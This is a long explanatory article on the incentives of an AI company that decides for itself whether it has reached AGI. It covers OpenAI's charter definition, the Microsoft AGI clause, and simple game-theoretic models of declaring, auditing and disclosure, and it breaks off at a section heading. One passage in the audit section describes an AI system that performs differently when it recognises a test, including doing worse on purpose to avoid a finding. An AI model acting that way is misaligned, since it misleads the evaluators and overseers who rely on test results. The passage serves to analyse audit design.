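# Incentives of an AI company that certifies its own AGI milestone

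## What it means for a company to certify its own AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that broadly matches or exceeds human ability. Some AI companies have signed contracts or made public promises whose terms change once AGI exists. In some of these arrangements, the company itself decides whether it does.

In late 2023, OpenAI stated on its website that its board would determine when the company had "attained AGI", and that any such system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", VentureBeat reported at the time. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had a right to use its technology, but that right would not cover the most valuable technology if OpenAI's board decided that a system was AGI. Three of the board's six members were OpenAI executives. Two lawyers told VentureBeat that the arrangement was unusual, though one of them, the University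 of Chicago law professor Anthony Casey, saw no legal obstacle to it.

A *trigger* is a condition that starts or ends an obligation in a contract or pledge; in the Microsoft deal, the trigger was reaching AGI. A *finding* is a decision, by whoever has the power to make it, that a trigger has or has not been met. A *declaration* is a company's announcement that it has made a finding of AGI. *Self-certification* is an arrangement in which the company bound by the trigger also makes the finding.

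A company can talk about having reached AGI without formally declaring it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange from a report in The New Stack. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) records that the clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had ended that April. Two years earlier, when the clause was still in force, the same remark would have raised legal questions.

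### The charter's definition, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition later gained legal weight because OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft used almost the same words, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

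Two people who know all the same facts about a system can disagree about whether it meets the definition, even though the definition seems clear on a first reading. Astra will serve as an example.

The charter's term "highly autonomous" sets no limit on how much human supervision a system can need. According to OpenAI, Astra needs very little supervision when it builds financial models, prepares tax returns or develops video games (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra fills out a draft tax return from a W-2, the form on which American employers report wages. Admirers and sceptics can both claim to be applying the charter here, because Astra completes the steps of the draft alone but a person still chooses the job, reads the result and signs it.

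Even the word "systems" is ambiguous. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which requires software to work out unfamiliar environments without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for the same model, 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Anyone making a finding has to choose which set-up to judge.

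It is also unclear which humans a system must beat to "outperform humans". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Neither standard is obviously right for judging work. Most adults, well educated or not, would do a company's accounts badly, so a system that does them better may still be worse than any accountant a company would hire.

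"Most" presumably means more than half, but the share depends on whether work is measured by pay or by headcount. Suppose that 100 people work in a small economy, 40 in desk jobs at $90,000 a year and 60 in hands-on jobs at $40,000. If a system beats people at every desk job and at none of the others, it outperforms them at 60 percent of the work by pay ($3.6 million out of $6 million) but only 40 percent by headcount. Someone measuring by pay would therefore announce AGI and someone measuring by headcount would not, even if they agreed completely about what the system can do.

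Price is a further difficulty with hands-on work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI lab Google DeepMind, thinks plumbers are fairly safe for now. In the lab's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he added that even when a robot can do the job, it will take quite a while to match a human plumber on cost. The charter also leaves open whether a robot outperforms a plumber if it fixes the pipe better but charges three times as much.

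Critics object most to the phrase "economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, says in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* that it contains "a value judgement". What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society rewards, and the phrase puts economic productivity ahead of qualities such as care and ethical judgement. Someone who looks after a parent at home, for example, does unpaid work that a stranger would be paid to do. Whether to count that work is a choice, and in an economy with a great deal of unpaid care, it could well decide whether a system meets the threshold of "most".

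The value of work also changes, partly because of AI. If a system translates documents for next to nothing, translators' pay falls, translation shrinks as a share of all paid work, and people move into jobs that the system does badly. Because of this shift, the system might never reach "most" if work is valued at current wages. It might have reached it some time ago if work is valued at the wages of 2018, when OpenAI published the definition.

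Better tests would narrow the disagreement about autonomy, but no test can settle whether to count work by pay or by number of workers, or which year's wages to use. Under self-certification, the company makes those choices.

Brockman said of Astra, "I think we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, which has a journal and conference on the subject, pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and that he was confident someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Walsh may be right about the eight-year-old, but that would not disprove a claim that Astra is AGI under the charter, because a system could fail at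 a child's puzzle and still beat people at most paid work. Quite possibly some of these people agree about what Astra can do and disagree only about what "AGI" means.

OpenAI has added to the confusion by also defining AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Johnson finds this second definition no easier to measure than the first.

### How the choice of definition moves the date

Legg's own definition of "minimal AGI" is a machine that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". This standard excludes physical work such as plumbing and doesn't require the machine to match professionals. But it is stricter in another way, because it doesn't limit the requirement to "most" tasks. A machine that fails at even one cognitive task people can typically manage is not minimal AGI, so Walsh's eight-year-old is a valid objection under this definition.

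A system could therefore satisfy the charter but fail Legg's test if it excelled at nearly all office work but failed at some small thing everyone can do. A system could also pass Legg's test without satisfying the charter. As Legg remarks, the typical person is no Mozart or Einstein, and a machine with typical abilities across the board might not outperform specialists at much of their work.

Legg places "full AGI" above minimal AGI. Full AGI covers everything human minds have achieved, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that in December 2025 Legg guessed minimal AGI was about two years off and full AGI would follow three to six years later. If a partner's licence lapses at AGI and the contract doesn't define the term, reading it as full AGI rather than minimal AGI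 would, by Legg's guess, give the partner three to six more years of use. Those could easily be the years that matter most for a licence to the most advanced AI in the world.

The size of the gap is only Legg's forecast, and it may already be too long. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, now expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Hassabis has a high standard in mind. The proposed "Einstein Test" would check whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could arrive at general relativity. His forecast would put something close to Legg's full AGI in 2028 or 2029, rather than the early 2030s that Legg's figures suggest. Still, even a gap of a year or two is a long time in a contract of this sort. Legg also says that people who give very different dates for AGI often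 turn out, when asked, to define it differently and to expect much the same future.

### What can hang on a finding

The consequence discussed so far is the loss of a licence. Companies have attached four other kinds of consequence to AGI or similar milestones.

When a company certifies its own AGI, some of its obligations end. The standard example is OpenAI's licence to Microsoft, which required OpenAI to share its technology only until it reached AGI. According to Fortune (2024), reaching AGI would change everything "to OpenAI's advantage".

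In other cases, certifying AGI triggers a payment. An investor might, for instance, promise a company a second instalment on the day it finds that it has built AGI. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, but the trigger is its share price. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, holds a warrant, which is a right to receive shares later. Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation gets significant additional equity if the share price has grown more than tenfold after 15 years. Anyone can look up the share price, even if they disagree with it. An AGI milestone has no such number attached unless the parties write one into their agreement.

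A company's finding about its own model can also create obligations for the company. In its charter, OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, but this commitment requires little until there is AGI to deploy. Findings about capabilities short of AGI can also create obligations, and OpenAI has already made one even though doing so delayed a release. Its published safety framework ties safeguards to the capability levels it tests for, and Astra was the first model it placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried recounts that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing once it had determined that Astra might reach this level, and then limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted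 testers.

The last kind of duty depends on a rival's progress. OpenAI promised in its charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. To keep this promise, the company has to assess somebody else's system.

### Why the company usually decides

The simplest reason for a company to certify its own AGI is that it has access to the system. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with Astra, but that model may not be the company's best. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the solution, and Astra then formalized and verified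 it. If any OpenAI system qualified as AGI that week, it was more likely the internal model, which the public could not use, than Astra.

The company also knows how informative its test results are. A score of 95 percent on an exam means very little if the questions and answers were in the model's training data, and many of the best tests are entirely public. The staff who assembled the data can best check whether a test was included. They have also seen the model fail in ways that published scores may never show. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind observe that companies often do not disclose the inner workings of new systems, which makes it hard for outsiders to establish even what is being tested.

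No government has taken the decision away either. A US executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give agencies up to 30 days' access to a model before a broad release, but it authorises no mandatory licensing or clearance. In August 2026 the European Commission gained powers to evaluate models, but only after they reach the market. These reviews concern safety, not AGI as a contractual milestone. The Next Web concludes that even on safety, OpenAI's own classification of Astra is the binding one.

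There is a case for leaving the decision with the company, at least when a nonprofit board makes it. Suzy Fulton, the other lawyer whom VentureBeat consulted, explained that OpenAI's board owed its duty to the mission of safe and broadly beneficial AGI, with humanity as the beneficiary, and that most of its members were meant to be independent and hold no equity in the company. This structure guards against greed, but it does less to keep the board well informed, because independent directors see mostly what the staff show them.

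Knowing the most about a system is a good reason for a company to be the main source of evidence about it, but not for the company to decide whether the system is AGI. Financial auditors know far less about a business than its managers do, so they rely on access to the books. Burnell and colleagues want something similar for tests of progress toward AGI, with an independent third party auditing both the tasks and the results. Legg would go further and give a team a month or two to look inside the system and search for failures. Both proposals require the company to grant access. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and should not be left to AI labs alone, but the document contains no procedure for deciding when AGI has arrived.

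When a company's duty depends on a rival's progress, the rival knows more about that progress than the company does. OpenAI can examine its own unreleased models closely, but to judge whether another company is close to AGI it has to rely on released products, published results and rumour. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, one of its main competitors, negotiated a deal to probe each other's models, which would have given OpenAI better evidence, but dropped it after reaching the contracts stage.

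## When early or late declaration pays: a worked model

A company that certifies its own AGI can declare it or stay silent. The model below, made for this reference, uses simple algebra and invented numbers to show when each choice pays. The numbers have no particular unit, but it may help to think of them as hundreds of millions of dollars.

Suppose that a company has built a system that might count as AGI under one of its contracts. Its choice depends on five quantities:

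- *q* is the chance, in the company's own estimate, that an impartial judge who knew all the facts would find that the system is AGI.
- *G* is what the company gains by declaring, such as the value of a licence that lapses.
- *L* is the cost of any duties that begin when it declares.
- *A* is the expected penalty for declaring when the judge would disagree. It equals the chance of a successful challenge multiplied by what the company would then lose.
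- *S* is the expected penalty for staying silent when the judge would have found AGI, calculated in the same way.

If a successful challenge to a wrong declaration would cost the company 100, and the chance of one is one in ten, A is 10. Assume that G and L are final, so the company keeps the gain and bears the duties even if a court later disagrees with it.

A company that declares gets G − L for certain and, with probability 1 − q, also incurs A. A company that stays silent gains nothing and, with probability q, incurs S. Declaring therefore pays when

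G − L − (1 − q)A > −qS

which rearranges to

**q > (A + L − G) / (A + S)**

The right-hand side is the cut-off, or how likely AGI has to be before the company declares it.

| Net gain from declaring (G − L) | A | S | Cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | Declares once AGI is more likely than not |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | Declares early |
| −8 | 10 | 10 | 0.9 | Declares late |
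| 8 | 100 | 100 | 0.46 | Declares slightly early |
| −8 | 100 | 100 | 0.54 | Declares slightly late |
| −1 (L = 1, G = 0) | 10 | 0 | 1.1 | Never declares |

If declaring AGI brings a net gain of 8 and the penalties are 10, the company declares even if it thinks there is only an 11 percent chance that the system is AGI. A clause that ends a partner's rights, like the one in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, encourages early declaration. If declaring has a net cost of 8 instead, the company waits until it is 90 percent sure. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival close to AGI encourages delay because keeping the promise would be expensive. At a 30 percent chance, the company would declare AGI under one contract and deny it under the other, even with the same engineers looking at the same system.

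### How far penalties help

When A and S are equal, the cut-off differs from 0.5 by the net gain divided by twice the penalty. Raising both penalties from 10 to 100 therefore shrinks the error from 0.4 to 0.04, but no finite penalty removes it. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) shows a similar result for a company that must tell a regulator what mix of tasks its AI system will face. The company can pass an audit more easily by declaring an easy mix, so the regulator fines it according to the gap between the declared and real mixes. Under fairly general conditions, no finite fine makes the declaration exactly truthful, but larger fines put a tighter limit on how much failure the company can hide.

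In the yes-or-no model, unequal penalties can do better. The cut-off is exactly 0.5 when A exceeds S by twice the net gain, so with a net gain of 8 and S at 10, A should be 26. But the contract's drafters would have to know the net gain years ahead, and the value of a licence to future AI is about as hard to forecast as AGI itself.

Large penalties are also limited by what a company can pay. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives*, study engineers who earn rewards when their product changes pass a noisy test and go live. If the firm can charge an engineer only a limited amount for a harmful change, the engineer can profit from testing a change even when the test loses money overall. An AI company that could go bankrupt is in a similar position, because it can't lose more than it has, whatever penalty the contract sets.

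The assumption that G and L are final makes the errors larger. If a court always caught a wrong declaration and reversed its effects, the company would enjoy the net gain only when it was right, and the cut-off would become A / (A + S + G − L). With penalties of 10, a net gain of 8 would then give a cut-off of 0.36 instead of 0.1, and a net cost of 8 would give 0.83 instead of 0.9. But a court's reversal may not undo all the effects, since a partner that gets its licence back after two years of litigation has still lost two years of access to the most advanced models.

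The last row of the table is the most worrying. The company faces a penalty for declaring wrongly, no penalty for staying silent wrongly, and duties that cost only 1. Even if it is certain that it has built AGI, declaring leaves it 1 worse off than staying silent. Raising the penalty for false declarations, A, to 1,000 doesn't help, because the cut-off only moves to 1.001. Adding a penalty for wrongful silence, S, does help. With S at 12 and A at its original value, the cut-off falls to 0.5. But penalising only wrongful silence encourages false declarations. If A is 0, S is 10 and the net gain is 1, the cut-off is −0.1, so the company declares whatever it has built.

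S is probably the smaller penalty for most companies, because wrongful silence has no specific date and the people who would have benefited from the company's duties may never learn that they were owed anything. A false declaration happens on a known date and often harms a partner that has lawyers.

### What an announcement tells a partner

A partner who hears a company announce AGI has to decide how much to believe. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the case in which claims carry no direct penalty and nobody can check them. An informed sender reports to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender can credibly report only a rough range, which gets rougher as their interests diverge.

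Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works through a numerical example. The sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and wants the receiver to act as if it were higher by a fixed amount, called the bias. If the bias is 0.1, the most the sender can credibly convey is whether the number is above or below 0.3. The receiver then acts on the average of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 wants the receiver to act on 0.4, which is halfway between those averages, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Once the bias reaches 0.25, no message conveys any information about the number.

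AGI clauses can be worse than this example, because the company may want the same answer whether or not it has reached AGI. Wolitzky notes that if the sender always wants a yes, its messages carry no information. A sensible partner would ignore the announcement and rely on its own evidence.

Under self-certification, however, a company's finding of AGI takes effect even if its partner doesn't believe it, whereas Sobel and Crawford assume that the receiver makes the decision and can discount what it hears. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) describes an earlier result by Wouter Dessein on when to hand a decision to a better-informed party. If talk is free and the conflict of interest is large enough, it is better to listen to that party but keep the decision. Kartik adds that if lying is costly enough, keeping the decision can be better regardless of the size of the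 conflict. This is another reason to let someone other than the company make the finding.

Kartik's own model is the closest of these to the cut-off model, because misreporting harms the sender, for example through a penalty after a random audit. Almost every sender still exaggerates. Receivers expect this and discount claims, so a sender who told the truth would seem worse than it is. Heavier penalties reduce the exaggeration, but some senders still make the highest claims, and receivers can't tell these senders apart. "We have built AGI" is about the highest claim an AI company can make, so it is the kind of claim that least helps receivers tell strong systems from weaker ones.

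### When silence is bad news

Talk becomes much more informative if people can check it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who can be vague or withhold facts but can't state anything false. If products have quality scores from 1 to 10, the seller of a 10 will publish the score. Buyers then know that an unpublished score is 9 at best, so the seller of a 9 publishes too, and so on down the scale. In the end buyers assume the worst about anything a seller withholds, and sellers disclose everything that matters.

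If outsiders could infer from a company's silence what its AGI test results showed, no penalty for silence would be needed. A partner whose contract rewards the company for reaching AGI would assume that unpublished results were poor, while the public would assume they were impressive if the company had pledged to take on duties at AGI. If a company had made both commitments, its silence would be harder to interpret, because it might be hiding poor results from the partner or impressive ones from the public.

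Milgrom acknowledges that his result requires buyers to be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders can't verify this about an AI company, because they don't know how many unreleased models it has or which tests it ran on them. Milgrom also considers buyers who can take in only a few facts out of many, in which case the salesman reports the most favourable ones. An AI company can likewise choose from hundreds of benchmarks and report only its best scores, all of them accurate.

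Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim of AGI is undefined until somebody specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. A small change in the mix of tasks can turn a pass into a fail. Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case. For contracts, that proof matters less than the missing definition, because a contract can tolerate occasional errors and needs a verdict on only one system at a time. The disputes over the charter's wording show how much the definition matters.

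A lab may also stay silent for commercial reasons that have little to do with whether its system is AGI. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds solid evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn the public. The warning helps people defend themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the lab is ahead, and the rival may speed up. Advanced labs have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often than less advanced ones whenever a warning carries some risk of speeding up a rival.

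A declaration of AGI would reveal progress even more directly. In the cut-off model, the cost of a rival's pursuit adds to L and is probably larger for a stronger system. Suppose that penalties are 10, other gains and costs cancel out, and pursuit costs the company 5 times q. The cut-off then rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If pursuit costs 10 times q, the cut-off is 1 and the company never declares. This assumes that the rival thinks it can still catch up. If it doesn't, it might slow down instead, which would give the company a reason to declare sooner.

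### When to pay for an audit

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asks which claims are worth the expense of checking. In one interpretation of his model, a firm borrows money for a project, and only the firm knows how much the project earned unless somebody pays for an audit. If audits can't be random, the best contract lets the firm pay a fixed sum without an audit when it does well, and pay less only if it submits to an audit. The two sides agree on this rule in advance, and the lender saves the expense of auditing reports that the firm has no reason to fake.

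Townsend also shows that random audits can do better. Suppose a company would gain 8 from a false claim and lose 100 if caught, and an audit costs 5. If each claim has a one-in-ten chance of being audited, the expected loss from a false claim is 10, which exceeds the gain and is enough to deter it. The average cost of auditing falls from 5 per claim to 0.5.

For a clause that frees the company from obligations, this means auditing declarations of AGI. The company benefits from staying silent when a clause creates duties, so an auditor has no obvious moment to step in. Inspections on random dates would suit these clauses better. Townsend gives the example of government bank audits, whose timing is somewhat random.

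Townsend assumes that an audit reveals the truth without error. An audit for AGI can't do that if competent auditors disagree about what to measure, or if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. deVadoss considers a system that fails less often when it detects an audit. If it fails at 20 percent of real tasks, recognises 80 percent of audit tasks and halves its failure rate on those, the auditor will measure a failure rate of about 12 percent. A company that wanted to avoid a finding of AGI would benefit from a system that did worse when it recognised a test.

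To remedy this, deVadoss proposes auditing real work. The auditor secretly chooses a random sample of tasks in advance, records the choice so that nobody can alter it, and marks the results afterwards. The system therefore cannot tell which tasks will be marked. This is harder to do with an unreleased model because it has no customers, although the auditor could sample tasks from the company's own staff.

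Even an accurate audit deters nobody if the result stays private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers how outside evaluators could work inside AI companies, describes an agreement under which the developer can block publication of the findings, but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. People would then know that the company had withheld a result and, like the buyers in Milgrom's model, would infer that it was probably unfavorable.

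### Pressures outside the formula

The cut-off model treats the company as one calculating person making one decision. A real company also has a reputation, which can suffer without any ruling. If it declares AGI and its customers then see the system fail at an ordinary job, they will trust its next claim less. It may also lose recruits if it stays silent while competitors boast. The company can get some of the publicity without a formal finding, as Brockman's remarks about Astra showed.

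People inside and around the company also want different things. Employees about to sell shares may want an early declaration, and so may safety staff if it would trigger new safeguards. An investor whose licence would lapse on declaration wants a late one, and can put pressure on the company if it also supplies the company's computers. Any of these people might influence the finding without changing G or L for the company as a whole.

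Sincere self-deception is harder to correct, because penalties affect what people choose to say, and people who have deceived themselves are already saying what they believe. Suppose an impartial observer would put q at 0.3, but the company's staff, after years of work on the system, honestly put it at 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, they declare. If there is no net gain, raising both penalties together leaves the cut-off at 0.5, so they still declare.

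The company may also be able to change q before anyone makes a finding. If it helped write the definition, it could weigh work by pay instead of headcount and so make a system qualify without improving it.

The company can also do this by designing the test. Wolitzky notes that a sender who can commit in advance to a rule for what it will reveal can often do better than one who simply talks. Suppose everyone agrees that a system has a 30 percent chance of being AGI, and a judge will rule that it is AGI if that chance reaches 50 percent. The company picks a test that every real AGI passes and that other systems pass three times in seven. Out of 100 such systems, 30 real AGIs and 30 others pass, so a system that passes has a 50 percent chance of being AGI. The judge therefore rules that 60 systems are AGI when only 30 are, even though the results are honest and the judge reasons correctly from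 them.

A company that didn't design the test can still take it many times. In the experiments that Liu and colleagues describe, a change with no effect passes the usual statistical threshold by luck about once in 40 tries. If a company runs independent tests on 40 systems that each have that chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The company could make 40 attempts quite quickly by varying the model and the software around it, and it need only announce the one that passed.

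## The Microsoft clause: an OpenAI finding that could end a partner's rights, 2019 to 2025

In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed money for computing power. OpenAI said that building a product to cover its costs would change its focus, so it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The offer excluded anything OpenAI built once it reached AGI.

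Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause, which would take effect if OpenAI reached AGI. The Information reports that people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, so the clause seemed unlikely to matter. Six years later, Microsoft was holding up a reorganisation of OpenAI because it wanted the clause removed.

### The contract of 2019

FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit, describes two agreements from July 2019. An investment agreement entitled Microsoft to profits of up to $20 billion. Under a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement, Microsoft would build a supercomputer to train OpenAI's models and be OpenAI's only cloud provider. Microsoft also got an exclusive licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for one year.

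Microsoft had little to lose from a finding of AGI while its licence was this narrow. Amendments in 2021 and 2023 widened its rights, and it built products such as Copilot, its AI assistant, on OpenAI's models. Each amendment increased what Microsoft would lose from a finding, but the definition of AGI dated from a time when almost nobody expected to use it.

Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial in a live blog, quote that definition from a 36-page agreement from 2019, presumably the collaboration agreement. It matches the charter's definition except that it uses "a highly autonomous system" where the charter uses "systems".

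The contract defines AGI as a single system, which could matter. Suppose OpenAI had three separate systems, each of which beat people at a different fifth of all paid work. Together they would cover 60 percent of it, which might be enough under the charter, but none would meet the contract's definition alone. The difference might not protect Microsoft for long, though, because OpenAI could put all three behind one chat window and call the result a single system.

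The evidence for the rest of the clause, including the board's power to make the finding, comes from OpenAI's public statements, court testimony and press reports. The Decoder traces the power to cut Microsoft off to the 2019 contract.

Accounts of what Microsoft stood to lose vary. OpenAI said in late 2023 that Microsoft's rights excluded AGI itself. Microsoft would have kept every earlier model and could have gone on selling Copilot with the last one before AGI, though customers might soon have preferred a rival's better product. Willison describes a broader loss, in which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would be "null and void". Microsoft would then have had to replace the model in Copilot or withdraw the product. OpenAI's version is probably right, because it comes from a party to the contract and a source gave Wired much the same account in 2025.

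Reports also disagree about whether Microsoft gained rights to AGI in 2023 or only in 2025. Two of them cover the day in May 2026 when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the trial. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that Microsoft's initial agreements gave it no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI, and that a corporate restructuring in 2025 added those rights. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out that the 2023 agreement already included AGI. Similarly, The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites an anonymous source who had earlier told The Information that they expected Microsoft to get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

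The later date is more likely. OpenAI published its statement excluding AGI several months after it signed the 2023 agreement, and Microsoft is unlikely to have spent 2025 fighting a clause that no longer affected it. Molo was also questioning a witness, not giving evidence. But he and the anonymous source may both have been referring to a real change, because the 2023 agreement added a further test that OpenAI might have had to pass before it could cut Microsoft off.

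### "Sufficient AGI"

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and the two companies amended their contract again but didn't publish the new terms. Wired described the terms in the summer of 2025, partly from anonymous sources, and its articles are the fullest account of how the clause worked by then.

OpenAI's board could find that a system was AGI under the charter's definition, and Microsoft could contest that finding only by suing. The board could also find that a system was *sufficient AGI*, meaning it could generate a set amount of profit. This finding needed Microsoft's agreement, which Microsoft could not unreasonably refuse. The contract also barred Microsoft from building AGI itself.

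The Information had reported the profit threshold for AGI in December 2024, using documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Willison quotes its report that OpenAI would reach AGI "only when" its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

The word "only" suggests that the board needed findings of both AGI and sufficient AGI before it could cut Microsoft off. OpenAI's public statement mentioned just the board's decision about AGI, and Wired's reporting doesn't fully settle whether that decision was enough. If it was, Microsoft had to rely on the courts, but if OpenAI also needed a finding of sufficient AGI, Microsoft had something close to a veto.

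The cut-off model gives a rough estimate of how much a veto would help. Suppose OpenAI's net gain from declaring AGI is 8 and its expected penalty for declaring wrongly is 10. The penalty for wrongly staying silent is zero here, because Microsoft would benefit from the silence and would never sue over it. If a wrong finding still takes effect, OpenAI declares once it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it has AGI. If Microsoft blocks every wrong finding, and OpenAI still incurs the penalty for trying, the cut-off rises to 56 percent.

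Microsoft would have had reason to block correct findings as well, which is presumably why the contract limited its right to refuse. Leases often contain a similar rule that a landlord may not unreasonably refuse to let a tenant sublet. Courts applying such a rule usually ask only whether a sensible landlord could have refused for the reasons given. Suppose OpenAI forecast profits of $120 billion from a new system and Microsoft's analysts forecast $70 billion. If both forecasts were careful, a judge might well have let Microsoft's refusal stand, even after finding OpenAI's forecast slightly more convincing.

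According to Wired, OpenAI only had to provide evidence that its system could earn the $100 billion, so a persuasive forecast could have satisfied the test while the company was still making losses. Some coverage missed this. The Decoder concluded that the threshold could be many years away because OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029. That would follow if OpenAI had to earn the money first. If it earned $20 billion a year from 2029, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2033, three years after Microsoft's access was due to expire anyway.

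A profit threshold is a poor test of intelligence. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody took that as proof of AGI. A very capable system could also fail the test if competitors sold something equally good and drove prices down. But judges often deal with profit forecasts, in disputes over lost earnings or a company's value, while they have no comparable experience of deciding whether software outperforms humans at most valuable work.

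The test makes more sense as protection for investors. Willison quotes a 2023 hypothetical by the columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, sends its investors a cheque for their capped return, and says "bye". Tying AGI to the investors' maximum profits would make it harder for OpenAI to cut investors off before it could afford to pay them that return. The protection was incomplete, because a reasonable forecast of those profits could still turn out wrong.

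### The $100 billion test and Microsoft's $92 billion

A second large figure came out at the trial, Microsoft's target of a $92 billion return on its early investment in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that the target appeared in Microsoft planning documents from early 2023. According to GeekWire, it came from a January 2023 memo from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to the board. Nadella confirmed the figure but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

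The court's ruling gives the limits on what Microsoft could take out of each investment, and they add up to exactly the same amount.

| Year | Microsoft invested | Initial limit on its return | Limit as a multiple of the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | 7.1 |

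GeekWire calls the $92 billion a projection, but it was also the most Microsoft could receive under the terms at the time. The figure is consistent with the profit test. If OpenAI's earliest investors were together entitled to about $100 billion, and Microsoft to $92 billion of that, the others would have been entitled to about $8 billion. Neither the reports of the profit test nor the accounts of the memo connect the two figures, so this is an inference from the arithmetic.

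The test didn't require enough profit to pay everybody. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said OpenAI would have needed $275 billion to pay all its investors their target amounts under the 2023 agreement. Luciano-Adams reports that the nonprofit's allocation was $6.08 billion, about 2 percent of the total. The nonprofit was also due any profits left after the investors had received their full amounts.

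Microsoft's limit was due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. Luciano-Adams applies the increase to the whole $92 billion, and Molo said in court that the sum would more than double in less than four years. The ruling applies the increase only to the $60 billion from 2023. In that case, the total would reach about $156 billion after four increases, instead of $191 billion, and would take more than five years to double. The ruling is probably more reliable, because the judge was describing the agreement itself, while Molo was working from a footnote in a memo.

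If the profit test followed the investors' entitlements, these increases would have made the AGI threshold harder to reach every year. A threshold of $100 billion would have risen to about $164 billion with the fourth increase, in January 2028, even if the other investors' entitlements stayed the same. OpenAI would then have had a reason to seek a finding sooner. Microsoft would have gained from delay because it would have kept its licence longer and been entitled to more money. If the contract instead fixed the threshold in dollars, only Microsoft's entitlement would have grown.

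### Each side's position

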